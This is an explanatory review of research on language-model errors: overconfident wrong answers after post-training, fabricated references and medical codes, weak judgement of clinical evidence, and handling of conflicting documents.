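If a model doesn't decline to answer, software might still catch a guess by checking the probability the model assigned to its words. This works only if wrong answers tend to have low probabilities. *The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five small open-weight models on 22,267 factual questions, before and after post-training. It measured confidence as the geometric mean of the probabilities of an answer's tokens, and counted the wrong answers with a confidence of at least 95%.

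The last two columns of the table put these counts in proportion, by giving the share of all such confident answers that were wrong.

| Model | Confident errors before | Confident errors after | Share wrong before | Share wrong after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 97 | 1,366 | 4% | 25% |
| Qwen3-8B | 50 | 1,768 | 3% | 26% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 38 | 596 | 3% | 11% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 56 | 560 | 3% | 11% |
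| Qwen3-14B | 104 | 2,061 | 4% | 23% |

Confident errors became 10 to 35 times as common after post-training. Part of the increase occurred because the models became more confident in general, including when they were right, but their confident answers also became less reliable. Before post-training, a confidence of 95% was roughly accurate, with about one answer in thirty wrong. Afterwards, between one in ten and one in four was wrong.

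Huang and colleagues attribute most of the increase in confident errors after post-training to changes in the models' parameters rather than to the chat format that post-trained models normally use, but their own counts suggest a more even split. When they gave three post-trained models the same plain prompts as the original versions, confident errors were still 4 to 14 times as common as before post-training. But dropping the chat format removed about half of the increase for Mistral-7B, two-thirds for Qwen3-8B and 85% for a LLaMA model. The counts for Qwen3-8B differ considerably between the two experiments, so the exact multiples are uncertain.

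There is some evidence of the same effect in a larger model. Kalai and colleagues reproduce OpenAI's results for GPT-4, whose probabilities on multiple-choice questions matched its accuracy well after pretraining but less well after reinforcement learning, a form of post-training. They expect the match to weaken somewhat, because a model that has learned to decline no longer imitates the statistics of its training text. The change is harmful when probability moves to a wrong answer instead of to "I don't know", as Huang and colleagues measured.

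Asking a question twice and comparing the answers would miss most of these errors. Huang and colleagues sampled ten new answers to each question that had produced a confident error, and for 68% of the errors the same false name came back repeatedly. Five methods applied after training, including warnings in the prompt and asking the model to correct itself, removed at most about 8% of confident errors when required to keep at least 97% of correct answers. Limiting how strongly post-training could favor one answer over another worked better, cutting confident errors in Mistral-7B by up to 35% compared with the standard method.

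## Supplying references and medical codes

A guess is especially hard to spot when the answer is an identifier, a name or number that refers to exactly one thing. Examples include journal references, DOIs (the permanent codes publishers give to articles) and the codes hospitals use for diagnoses.

Identifiers have a regular format. A reference, for example, lists authors, year, title, journal, volume and pages, so a model that has seen millions of references can easily produce one that looks right. But the details are mostly arbitrary. Nothing about a study of depression determines which page it starts on, so a model can't work out the page number the way it could work out a sum. The details also have to be exact. Unlike a museum's opening year, which is still nearly right if it is off by one, a DOI with one wrong digit leads nowhere or to someone else's article.

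A database lookup usually shows whether an identifier exists, so researchers have been able to count invented ones on a scale that would be impossible for ordinary statements.

### The parts of an invented reference

In *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, Niimi (2025) asked GPT-4.1 for recent papers on RFM analysis, which marketers use to rank customers by how recently, how often and how much they buy. The model supplied a complete reference to a paper that does not exist.

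| Part | What the model wrote | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|
| Authors | Chitturi, Raghunathan, Sciandra and Sikora | At least the first two names come from a real study |
| Start of title | RFM and CLV | Another real paper |
| Rest of title | Using Customer Data for Improved Decision Making | Invented |
| Journal | Journal of Direct, Data, and Digital Marketing Practice | A real journal |
| Volume, issue and pages | 12(1), 1–10 | Invented |

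Each part of a made-up reference is a likely continuation of what comes before it. A phrase about customer data is plausible after "RFM and CLV", and a marketing journal is plausible after that title. The model predicts one token at a time, and this process doesn't check whether the parts together match a real paper.

Niimi then had the model produce 100 references on 20 topics in computer science, again without search. Of these, 15 were right in every detail, 68 described a real paper with some details wrong, and 17 were invented. For real papers, the model's version was closer to the true record when the paper had more citations (a correlation of 0.75 with the logarithm of the citation count). Above roughly 1,200 citations, the model reproduced records almost word for word. It got titles and first authors right at much lower citation counts than journals and page numbers.

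### From GPT-4o to the models of 2026

In *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, Linardon, Jarman and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o for literature reviews on three mental disorders. Major depressive disorder is well known and heavily researched, binge eating disorder less so, and body dysmorphic disorder least of all. For each disorder, the model wrote a general review and a specialized one on digital treatments. The researchers looked up all 176 references and found that 35 (20%) matched no publication.

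| Disorder | Invented, general review | Invented, specialized review | Invented overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major depressive disorder | 1 of 35 | 3 of 33 | 6% |
| Binge eating disorder | 6 of 36 | 11 of 24 | 28% |
| Body dysmorphic disorder | 10 of 31 | 4 of 17 | 29% |

The last column fits the data-frequency explanation, but it comes from only two reviews per disorder, so one bad review can change a rate considerably. The middle columns fit less well, because a narrower topic came with more invented references for binge eating disorder but not for body dysmorphic disorder. GPT-4o was already an older model when it was tested in June 2025, and it worked without retrieval.

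Of the 141 references that did exist, 64 contained at least one error, most often in the DOI. GPT-4o also attached 33 DOIs to invented references, and 21 of these led to real articles on unrelated subjects. A working DOI is therefore weak evidence that a reference is real unless the title on the page matches the one cited.

*Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (Topaz, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to a repetition on newer models. The researchers removed one reference from each of 69 passages in biomedical papers and asked the models to supply it without web search. This is probably harder than writing a review, because the passage sets the subject and the model can't choose the papers it knows best. Across all 26 models, released from 2023 to 2026, 55% of responses were invented references, compared with 35% for the five models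 released in 2026.

| Model | Real paper with a working identifier | Authors right, among these | Everything right, among all responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.6% | 78.7% | 54.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 75.8% | 68.4% | 48.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 76.6% | 28.7% | 19.9% |

The two Claude models found real papers equally often, but Sonnet 4.5 usually got the authors wrong. When the models made errors, they typically gave the correct first author and invented the co-authors, probably because most texts shorten author lists to something like "Smith et al.", so the first author's name appears far more often than the others.

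Claude Opus 4.8 invented references for 10% of requests, the lowest share, mainly because it declined 52% of them. Of the references it did supply, 21% were inventions. Sonnet 4.5, which rarely declined, invented 13%. Declining so often reduced the number of false references from Opus 4.8, but it gave users no more reason to trust the references they did receive.

Newer models may also invent more references simply because they cite more. *ResearchMath-14K* (2026) compared open-weight models from DeepSeek, Kimi and Qwen on mathematics without internet access. It reports that the 2026 versions gave far more references than their predecessors, so each answer contained more false ones even where the share of false ones had not risen. It offers the plausible but untested explanation that training with search tools teaches models to cite routinely, and that they keep doing so when the tools are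 missing.

### References with search switched on

Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, set an easier task. They gave GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash the title and first author of 931 papers and asked for each full reference, with web search on. The models got 83.6% of the individual details right, but only 50.9% of the references were entirely correct. Some references had a single wrong detail, while in others the authors, title and venue were all wrong, as if the model had described a different paper.

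Accuracy on individual details fell by 27.7 points from the most-cited papers to the newest ones. Rao and Callison-Burch conclude that models rely heavily on stored knowledge even when they can search. New papers are also harder to find, however, which weakens the drop as evidence for this. GPT-5's stored knowledge ends in October 2024, but its accuracy on AI papers still fell from 59.7% for those published in 2025 to 34.6% for those from 2026. Because both groups were published after that cutoff, this part of the decline has to come from search.

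A program can copy a record more reliably than a model can write one. Rao and Callison-Burch built a tool that fetches a paper's record from bibliographic databases, and models then used the record to correct their first attempt at the reference. The share of fully correct references rose from 50.9% to 78.3%. The gain was smaller when the models searched and corrected in a single step.

Web addresses show a similar pattern. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tested the links that ten search-enabled systems gave as sources. Between 5% and 18% of each system's links did not work. To tell invented links from pages that had gone offline, they looked for old copies in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages. Between 3% and 13% of all links had no archived copy and probably never existed,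 although the archive misses some real pages. When three models could test their own links and replace the bad ones, fewer than 1% of the final links were confirmed dead.

Long lists of references seem riskier than short ones. *Comparative evaluation of artificial intelligence–assisted literature search tools*, a test on heart disease, found no invented references in lists of up to ten. In longer lists, ChatGPT-5 invented ten references, all after the eleventh item and nine on a single emerging topic. *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5* found that the default version of ChatGPT-5 invented 7% of 2,736 references on orthopedic guidelines, and that fewer than half were right in every detail. The tasks in these tests differ too much to show exactly how much search contributes, but it seems to make wholly invented papers much less common while leaving many wrong details.

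### Invented references in published papers

Some of these references end up in the scientific literature. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from four collections.

| Collection | Contents | Estimated share invented, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv | Preprints in physics, mathematics and computing | 0.39% |
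| bioRxiv | Preprints in biology | 0.21% |
| SSRN | Preprints in social science, law and the humanities | 1.91% |
| PubMed Central | Published biomedical articles | 0.27% |

They estimate that the four collections gained about 147,000 invented references in 2025, assuming the trend up to August continued to the end of the year.

Zhao and colleagues estimate the share of invented references by counting titles that match nothing in large bibliographic databases, without deciding whether any particular reference is invented. Some titles failed to match even before language models were common, because of misprints or sources that the databases don't cover. This share was stable until late 2022, so they treat it as the normal level of error and count only the rise above it. For example, if the share rose from 0.5% to 0.9%, the estimate would be 0.4%. The method assumes that ordinary errors did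 not become more common. The rate was higher in papers whose wording suggested heavier use of language models, which supports the link to AI.

The false references also tend to name famous researchers. The real researchers named in them had 58% more citations than those named in comparable genuine references. This fits the correlated-categories explanation, since a model may treat a field's best-known researchers as likely authors of any paper in it.

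In *Fabricated citations*, an audit published in *The Lancet*, Topaz, Roguin and Gupta (2026) instead judged references one by one. They compared the cited title in each of 97 million references with the title listed under its PubMed number, which identifies an article in the main biomedical database. When the two differed, a language model screened out loosely worded titles, such as one that shortened a long title about people with intellectual disabilities to "young adults with ID". The researchers then searched four databases for the remaining titles. They recorded a clerical error if a title turned up under another number and counted the reference as fabricated if it turned up nowhere.

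Researchers found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. The share of papers with at least one rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 by early 2026. Most of the affected papers had only one or two, but CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) describes a paper on urinary surgery in which 18 of 30 references were false. Language models may not be the only cause, since businesses that sell fraudulent papers also produce false references.

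Three reviewers checked 500 of the audit's results by hand and agreed with 91% of them, but nobody measured how many fabricated references the audit missed. Ella Flemyng of Cochrane, which reviews medical evidence, told Retraction Watch that the audit gave too little detail about its methods (*One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis*, 2026).

Both studies show a steep rise from 2024, but to different levels. In late 2025, the *Lancet* audit found about 51 invented references per 10,000 papers, or roughly 0.013% of the references it could check. Zhao and colleagues' estimate for PubMed Central is about 20 times as high. One likely reason is that the audit left out the 23% of references without a PubMed number, a group where invented references would tend to fall because a nonexistent paper has no number of its own.

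### How detection can mislead

Invented references are hard to count because they are rare, while ordinary citation errors are common. In January 2026, an audit of 50 survey papers about language models reported that 17.0% of their references did not lead to any source. In November, the audit's author withdrew that figure and replaced it with 0.14%. İlter (2026) explains what went wrong in *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*

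The first audit extracted references from PDF files. Where the extracted text had lost the space after a DOI, the software included the next word in the DOI, and the lookup failed. It also mistook fragments of tables for references, and it extracted no references from 16 of the 50 papers. For the second audit, İlter read the bibliographies from the authors' source files and reviewed the doubtful cases individually. Only 13 of 9,012 references were invented. The first audit had flagged 939 references but none of these 13, nine of which were in papers it had failed to read.

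Nine of the invented references combined parts of real papers, much like the marketing reference above. One listed the wrong authors, title, conference and DOI for REPE, a real language-processing method. Two others had the correct identifier for the paper they distorted, so checking only the identifier would not have caught them.

The new rate is also uncertain, because 11 of the 13 invented references came from two papers. A different sample of 50 surveys could easily give a rate several times higher or lower. But the new rate is of the same order of magnitude as Zhao and colleagues' 0.39% for arXiv, where the surveys also appeared. Their method is less vulnerable to the original mistake because it subtracts the earlier level of error, which also removes extraction errors that stay constant over time.

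Checking by hand made a similar difference in *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026). The researchers' software flagged references in 2,950 papers from language-processing conferences, but they could confirm an invented reference in only 295. They confirmed one in about 5% of papers with a single flagged reference and in 77% of papers with four or more.

Publicly available tools have the same weakness. Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, tested five on 104 references. The most sensitive, RefChecker, caught 32 of the 33 faulty references but also flagged 36 of the 71 sound ones. If four references in 1,000 were invented, a tool with these error rates would probably flag all four along with about 500 genuine ones, so an editor who treated each flag as proof of misconduct would almost always be wrong.

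### Medical codes and the frequency explanation

Medical codes are more arbitrary than references, since a number has no words that hint at its meaning. SNOMED CT is a standard dictionary that gives a number to each clinical finding, procedure and body part. The last digit of each number is a check digit calculated from the others, so software can catch most typing errors.

*Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (Born, Kambhatla and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 on coding hospital discharge summaries. When the models worked from stored knowledge, 11% to 19% of the codes they produced did not exist in the current US edition of the coding system. Nearly all of the distinct nonexistent codes also broke the rules for constructing a code, mostly because the check digit was wrong. A short program could therefore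 reject almost all of them without a list of valid codes.

The program would not catch real codes for the wrong concept, which were more common than nonexistent codes. When the researchers marked the phrases to code, Claude Opus 4.6 gave the right code for 45%, a nonexistent code for 14% and a real but wrong code for 41%. The test may understate the model's accuracy, because Born and colleagues work mainly for Emtelligent, which sells a rival product, and they used its software to produce much of the answer key. The share of nonexistent codes does not depend on that key.

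Retrieval almost eliminated the nonexistent codes. Software offered the model the five dictionary entries closest to each phrase, and the model picked one, so it couldn't choose the right code if the search left it out. With retrieval, Opus 4.6 correctly coded only 25% of the concepts in the documents, compared with 55% when it relied on stored knowledge.

The models were hardly more likely to invent codes for rare concepts than for common ones. The correlation between how common a concept was and how often the models invented a code for it was −0.04. This is a much weaker link than we would expect from the data-frequency explanation, which did well on obscure facts. The phrases that most often led to invented codes were abbreviations such as MCV and MCH, which stand for routine blood measurements.

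The result is less of a contradiction than it appears, mainly because Born and colleagues estimated how common each concept is from 100,000 discharge summaries rather than from the models' training data. Doctors write "MCV" constantly but have little reason to write the SNOMED number beside it. A model learns a connection from texts that mention both things together, as the example of Dante and Florence showed. Every citation of a paper puts its title, first author and journal together in this way. Citation counts are therefore a reasonable guide to how often a reference appears in the training data, but the number of times a blood test is mentioned in discharge summaries is a poor guide to how often its code appears there.

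The studies also measured different errors. Born and colleagues' correlation covers only codes that don't exist, so it would miss any tendency to confuse a rare concept's code with another real one. Niimi measured how accurately a model described real papers. Niimi also used the logarithm of the citation count, which suits an effect that grows with each tenfold increase. Born and colleagues do not mention this adjustment, and a correlation without it can make such an effect look weaker than it is.

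GPT-4o could also choose which papers to cite. A review of depression needs about 30 references from an enormous literature, so a model can keep to famous ones. Body dysmorphic disorder has been studied less, so there are fewer famous papers to choose from. A model that codes a discharge summary can't choose, because it must find the code for whatever the patient has.

Frequency could still matter less for codes than for references. To find out, researchers would have to take a model with public training data, count how often each code appears beside its term, and compare that count with the model's errors.

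## Summing up medical studies that disagree

A doctor asking whether a treatment works may give a model a dozen studies, some of which found a benefit and some of which did not. The model doesn't have to recall or look up anything, but it must still decide how much each study should count.

### How reviewers reach a verdict

In a systematic review, researchers search for all the studies on a narrow question, then judge how far each study's size, design and conduct could have distorted its result. They call this danger the risk of bias. Cochrane publishes the best-known reviews. A review takes 67 weeks on average, according to Polzak, Lozano and colleagues (2025) in *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?*

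Reviewers can often pool the results in a meta-analysis. One Cochrane review combined the two-year results of two trials of the cholera vaccine Shanchol. The risk ratio was 0.24, meaning that vaccinated people caught cholera 24% as often as unvaccinated people.

| | Risk ratio | 95% confidence interval | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| First trial | 0.24 | 0.19 to 0.30 | 50.8% |
| Second trial | 0.55 | 0.41 to 0.74 | 49.2% |
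| Pooled | 0.36 | 0.16 to 0.81 | |

The trials' intervals don't overlap, so chance alone probably doesn't explain the difference. Each trial's weight is proportional to 1/(*s*² + τ²), where *s* is the standard error of the logarithm of its risk ratio (0.11 and 0.15) and τ² is an estimate of how much the true effect varies between trials (0.33). If the reviewers had ignored this variation, the pooled ratio would have been 0.32, with a much narrower interval of 0.27 to 0.38.

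Reviewers also rate the certainty of each finding as high, moderate, low or very low, using a system called GRADE. *EvidenceAgentBench* (Gumus, 2026) matches each level to specific wording: a plain statement for high certainty, "probably" for moderate, "may" for low and "very uncertain" for very low. A review can therefore conclude that an effect is uncertain even if every study finds an effect in the same direction.

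### The same studies, given to 24 models

Polzak and colleagues built a test called MedEvidence from 284 findings in 100 Cochrane reviews. Each question compares an outcome between two treatments. The models received the studies behind the finding, but not the review, and had to choose one of five answers: higher, lower, no difference, uncertain effect or insufficient data.

Three trials tested whether closing a small hole in the heart with a device prevents strokes better than medicines do. The first two found no significant difference, with P values of 0.37 and 0.34. A P value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the treatments were equally good, and researchers usually call a result significant when it is below 0.05. The third trial found P = 0.08 when it compared patients by the treatment they were assigned, 0.03 when it counted only those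 who followed the plan, and 0.007 when it grouped patients by the treatment they actually received.

Reviewers normally rely on comparing patients by the treatment they were assigned, because patients who stick to a plan may differ from those who don't. On that basis, none of the trials showed a clear benefit, and the review concluded "no difference". Sixteen of the 24 models gave the same answer. DeepSeek V3 reported all the results accurately but gave weight to the third trial's other analyses and answered "uncertain effect".

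DeepSeek V3 was nevertheless the best model overall, with 62.4% of its answers correct (95% confidence interval 56% to 68%). GPT-4.1 scored 60.4%. These scores date from May 2025 and are now mainly of historical interest. There were 53 questions that no model answered correctly.

### Too little doubt about weak studies

Models did best when the correct answer was "higher" or "lower". They did slightly worse on "no difference" and "insufficient data", and worst on "uncertain effect", which they rarely chose and often confused with "no difference". To a doctor, "no difference" suggests that either treatment will do, while "uncertain effect" means that one could be much better but nobody knows whether it is.

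A question about COVID-19 in schools, which all 24 models got wrong, shows the confusion. The only study compared daily testing with ten days of isolation for contacts of pupils and staff. The rate of symptomatic infections with testing was 0.96 times the rate with isolation (interval 0.75 to 1.22). The reviewers called the effect uncertain because the interval was wide and many staff test results were missing. DeepSeek V3 had the full article but answered "no difference" and mentioned neither problem. It also overlooked that the question was about all infections, not only symptomatic ones.

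Accuracy rose steadily with the certainty that reviewers assigned to the evidence. Polzak and colleagues conclude that models lack scientific skepticism towards weak findings. The trend alone is weaker support for this than it looks, because findings with very low certainty are also the most likely to have "uncertain effect" as the correct answer. The trend therefore partly repeats the result for verdicts. The school study is more direct evidence because the reasons for doubt were in the text.

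In *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations*, Tayebi Arasteh (2026) asked 22 open-weight models to grade the evidence behind short clinical claims, and they did no better than chance. A simple classifier could partly recover the correct grades from the models' internal states, but it relied mostly on the claims' wording. The models saw only the claims, not the studies, so we can infer little from this about how well they judge a study they can read.

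### Size, thinking, medical training and instructions

Within model families, accuracy on MedEvidence rose substantially from 7 billion to 70 billion parameters but little beyond that. Thinking did not consistently help. DeepSeek V3 scored higher than its thinking counterpart, R1, but a version of Llama 3.3 70B trained on R1's output scored higher than the ordinary version.

Additional training on medical text usually lowered accuracy. Some of the loss came from badly formed answers, and the medical model OpenBioLLM 8B never gave a valid one. *MedMeta* (Ha, Favre and Portet, 2026) found a small benefit on a similar task, writing the conclusions of 81 meta-analyses. Without the studies, MedGemma 27B scored 2.17 out of 5 and the general model it was based on scored 1.77. With the abstracts of all the studies, they scored 2.72 and 2.58. Medical training seems mainly to add knowledge, which matters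 less once the model has the evidence.

Polzak and colleagues also tried telling models to act as Cochrane reviewers, describe each study's design and population, and grade its evidence. This helped the five weakest models, but DeepSeek V3's accuracy fell by nearly 20 points. Accuracy still depended on the certainty of the evidence. So a doctor can't assume that asking a model to grade the studies will make its conclusion more reliable.

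### Whether disagreement causes the errors

In MedEvidence, DeepSeek V3 was right on 92% of questions where all the studies agreed with the review, but on only 41% where none did. This seems at first to be strong evidence that conflicting studies cause the model's errors.

However, DeepSeek V3 also determined which studies agreed with the review. It answered each question from one study at a time, and a study counted as agreeing if that answer matched the review's verdict. For a question with a single study, "agreement" therefore means little more than that DeepSeek V3 got the question right. The other models' accuracy also rose with agreement. That evidence is less circular, but questions that are hard for one model tend to be hard for others.

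The measure also compares each study with the review rather than with the other studies. The school question has only one study, so there is no conflict between studies, but its agreement is still zero if DeepSeek V3 gave the same answer when it measured agreement. Accuracy was lowest where no studies agreed with the review. If conflict between studies were the main cause of errors, accuracy should have been lowest where only some agreed.

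Accuracy on MedEvidence showed no clear trend with the number of studies, and no model reached 60% on questions with just one study. Longer inputs lowered accuracy for many models, but not for those with more than 100 billion parameters, such as DeepSeek V3. Conflict between studies therefore can't explain most of the errors. A better explanation is that reviewers sometimes pool results or discount weak ones to reach a verdict that no single study states, and models often fail to do this.

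Conflicting evidence can still lower accuracy by itself. In *When Evidence Conflicts*, Han, Lan and Kilicoglu (2026) asked six small models the same health questions with a correct web page alone and with a contradicting page added. Adding the contradicting page lowered average accuracy from 92% to 83% or 71%, depending on the order of the pages.

For research papers, the best evidence comes from Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Evidence Conflicts*. They gave newer models 3,602 questions, each with two to four abstracts, so length can hardly explain the differences. The table shows how often a model's conclusion matched the one reviewers had approved. The models had information on which kind of evidence they were facing and how to handle it.

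| Model | Findings agree | Study conditions explain the conflict | Conflict remains | Abstracts don't answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 92% | 93% | 34% | 100% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 96% | 93% | 19% | 100% |
| MiniMax-M3.1-Flash | 95% | 93% | 13% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 92% | 92% | 10% | 100% |

In the second column, the abstracts seem to contradict each other, but the question specifies the conditions, such as the type of cell. The models had little trouble picking the relevant finding in these cases. They failed when nothing in the question resolved the contradiction and they had to decide which study deserved more weight. GPT-6.1 Terra ran without thinking and Gemini 3.6 Flash with a minimal amount, so both might do better at higher thinking settings.

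Across the eight models tested, 69% of the failures on unresolved conflicts were answers that did not commit to a main conclusion, and only about 1.5% came from misunderstanding the evidence. In MedEvidence, models were instead reluctant to call an effect uncertain, but the two tests reward different answers. A Cochrane review may conclude that an effect is uncertain, whereas Zhang and colleagues required one main conclusion, with the opposing findings given as limitations.

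In the worked examples, DeepSeek V3 gave a hedged answer to the stroke question, where the trials appeared to differ, and a confident answer to the school question, where a single flawed study gave a clear result. Both answers suggest the same weakness, that the model's confidence depended more on visible disagreement than on the quality of the evidence.

### The case for the models

The correct answer in these tests is one group's judgment, and other experts might disagree. Polzak and colleagues did not give the same studies to a second team of reviewers, so there is no human score to compare with the 62%. In *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?*, Jung, Diniz and colleagues (2026) had two doctors judge whether Cochrane reviews supported, contradicted or did not address individual statements. The doctors agreed on only 69% of the statements, even with the review in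 front of them.

The labels in MedEvidence also omit some of the reviewers' caution, changing "no significant difference" to "no difference" and "may reduce" to "lower". In the stroke question, P = 0.08 does not show that the treatments are equally good, so "uncertain effect" is a defensible answer. The models also often had less information than the reviewers, because full text was available for only 114 of the 329 articles and abstracts rarely mention missing data.

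Zhang and colleagues also acknowledge that the evidence may partly support other conclusions. In 42% of Gemini 3.6 Flash's failures on unresolved conflicts, at least one abstract supported the model's conclusion, but the reviewers had not chosen it. Counting these answers as acceptable would raise the model's score from 34% to about 62%. That is probably too generous, because one supporting abstract may be much weaker than the evidence against it.

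Review conclusions also change over time. Gumus compared recent Cochrane reviews with their earlier versions and found that the conclusion on the main outcome had changed for 11 of the 29 questions that could be compared. A model that disagrees with an old review may therefore be right about the treatment, even if it misjudged the studies it was given.

For these reasons, the gap between 62% and 100% does not measure how much worse models are than experts. The answer to the school question is still a failure, because the model ignored problems that were in the article.

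### Finding a review that already exists

Models do much better when they can report an existing review instead of producing their own. Gumus gave four open-weight models tools to search the medical literature and asked them 65 questions from Cochrane reviews published between July and October 2026. Another model graded the answers, using criteria that no doctor had yet checked. Answers failed 2.3% of the time when the model had read the relevant review and 29.8% of the time when it had never found it. Gumus didn't assign which models read the review, so harder questions may explain some of this gap, but a large gap remained between answers to the same question.

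Jung and colleagues hid the reviews and had models find the studies themselves. Each answer's score combines how many of its statements the review supports with how many of the review's points it covers. The reviews' own conclusions scored 0.95 out of 1. The best system in the main test, o3-deep-research, scored 0.51 when it could find the review and 0.34 when it couldn't. The newer GPT-6.1 Sol scored 0.41 without the review. The researchers examined 20 logs. In 18, the model made mistakes in combining the evidence, such as overstating its certainty, and in 6 it had problems finding or choosing sources.

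How often a review appears in the training data may also matter, because a model can remember a well-known review. Wang and Chen (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Evidence-Based Clinical Question Answering*, found that each doubling of a review's citations was associated with about 30% higher odds of a correct answer. At that rate, a model with a 50% chance of answering correctly about one review would have about a 70% chance on a review with ten times as many citations.

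In Gumus' test, 18% of the answers from models that had read the right review overstated its finding. These answers typically gave the right direction of effect and an acceptable level of certainty, but stated the effect as fact. A doctor who reads in an AI answer that a treatment "makes little or no difference" should therefore check whether the review said that it "may" make little or no difference.

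## Using documents that contradict each other or the model

A model that searches the web to find out whether aspartame causes cancer, or which supplier delivered on time, will often retrieve pages that disagree. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) describes three usual types of conflict. Documents in the context can contradict one another, a document can contradict the model's stored knowledge, or the stored knowledge can contradict itself. In the last case, the answer may change with the wording of the question.

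When documents disagree, users can read them and compare what they say. But users can't read the model's stored knowledge, so if a document contradicts it, they may never learn of the conflict unless the model mentions it.

### Which page wins

For *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) built ConflictingQA, a collection of contentious yes-or-no questions with real web pages on both sides. GPT-4 wrote the questions, on subjects from pharmacology to work-life balance. The researchers turned each question into two opposite statements, searched Google for both, and kept the pages where two language models agreed on which side the page took.

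They then gave a model one "yes" passage and one "no" passage and had it answer using only these two. A passage's win rate is how often the model's answer matches it across such pairings. Suppose a "yes" passage on aspartame is paired with five "no" passages, and each pair is shown in both orders. If the model answers yes in seven of the ten trials, the passage's win rate is 70%.

Relevance to the question mattered most. Adding a sentence at the top of a passage saying it was about the question raised its win rate substantially, while adding scientific references or making the tone more neutral had little effect or lowered it. The models tested are old, including Llama 2 and GPT-4, and even among them the strong correlation between relevance and win rate did not hold for GPT-4.

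Requiring a yes-or-no answer also hides the fact that many contradictions are only apparent. On the question of whether coral snakes live in Africa, one page describes Old World species, which do, and another describes American species. A good answer would mention both, but a yes-or-no test can't give credit for that.

### Checking each claim against each document

*ConflictScore* (Liu, Halfaker and colleagues, 2026) measures how well a longer answer acknowledges disagreement among its sources. A language model splits the answer into single claims, then compares each claim with each document separately and labels the document as supporting the claim, contradicting it or irrelevant to it. A claim is conflicted if at least one document supports it and at least one contradicts it.

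Two scores follow, and lower is better for both:

- *ConflictScore-Count* is the share of claims that are conflicted.
- *ConflictScore-Ratio* takes the number of contradicting documents for each claim, divides it by the number of supporting and contradicting documents together, and averages the result over all claims.

In the paper's example, 4 of the 6 claims are conflicted, so the count score is 0.67. The ratio score is 0.38. The claims and document counts below are invented, but they produce the same two scores.

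| Claim about unlimited vacation time | Support | Contradict | Conflicted | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It benefits employees | 1 | 3 | Yes | 0.75 |
| Employees take more days off | 2 | 2 | Yes | 0.50 |
| Fewer employees leave | 1 | 1 | Yes | 0.50 |
| Productivity rises | 2 | 2 | Yes | 0.50 |
| The contract sets no number of days | 4 | 0 | No | 0 |
| Managers still approve requests | 3 | 0 | No | 0 |

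A test that only checks whether some document supports each claim would give this answer full marks. To improve its ConflictScore, the model has to qualify its claims. A document counts as supporting a claim if it supports part of it, so documents on both sides would support "employees at some firms take more days off, but at others they take fewer", and there would be no conflict.

Liu and colleagues had three models write a three-paragraph report on each of 100 contested subjects from ConflictingQA, using the conflicting pages. One prompt didn't mention disagreement, a second asked the model to hedge and consider all perspectives, and a third gave detailed rules for attributing statements and noting conflicts. The table shows the share of claims that were conflicted.

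| Model | Plain prompt | Balanced prompt | Detailed rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 51% | 50% | 50% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 53% | 51% | 51% |
| Qwen3-32B | 54% | 52% | 56% |

About half of the claims gave only one side of a disagreement, and asking the models for balance changed little. But all three models are small, and larger ones might follow the instructions better.

The scoring may also understate the benefit of the detailed rules. If a report attributes one view to document A and the opposite view to document B, the method can split this into two one-sided claims and count both as conflicted, even though the reader has seen both sides. It also gives an expert body and a conspiracy website equal weight, and a single dissenting page is enough to make a claim conflicted. The models mostly sided with the majority of their sources. The ratio scores were only 0.14 to 0.19, so on average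 at most about a third of the relevant documents contradicted a conflicted claim.

Telling a model which of its claims have conflicting evidence can help. Liu and colleagues did this on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, and the accuracy of four models rose by 1 to 4 points. In one failure, a model correctly answered that Singapore bans only the import and sale of chewing gum, then changed its answer because several retrieved pages said that chewing gum itself is illegal.

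### One false summary among true records

Larger models can also fail when documents disagree, especially when they search for the documents themselves. In one of the 100 tasks in *DRNOISE* (2026), the model must find the supplier that held a current safety certificate on 31 March 2024 and delivered all its March shipments on time. No document names the supplier, so the model has to combine a vendor directory, certificate dates and shipment records. Two separate sets of records lead to the right answer, Brindle Components. A second version of the task adds one ordinary-looking trade review that names Orison Fabrication instead.

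| Model | Correct with records only | Correct with one false summary added |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96.3% | 26.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.7% | 1.0% |
| MiMo v2.5 | 82.0% | 1.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.7% | 15.7% |

Only the false summary differs between the two versions, so the drop is strong evidence that conflict can cause errors by itself.

Part of the reason seems to be that models stop searching too soon. GPT-5.4 averaged 7.1 searches per task without the false summary and 4.5 with it. When the researchers put all the records into its context, it got all 100 tasks right without the false summary and 91 with it. The model could therefore usually weigh the evidence once it had all of it.

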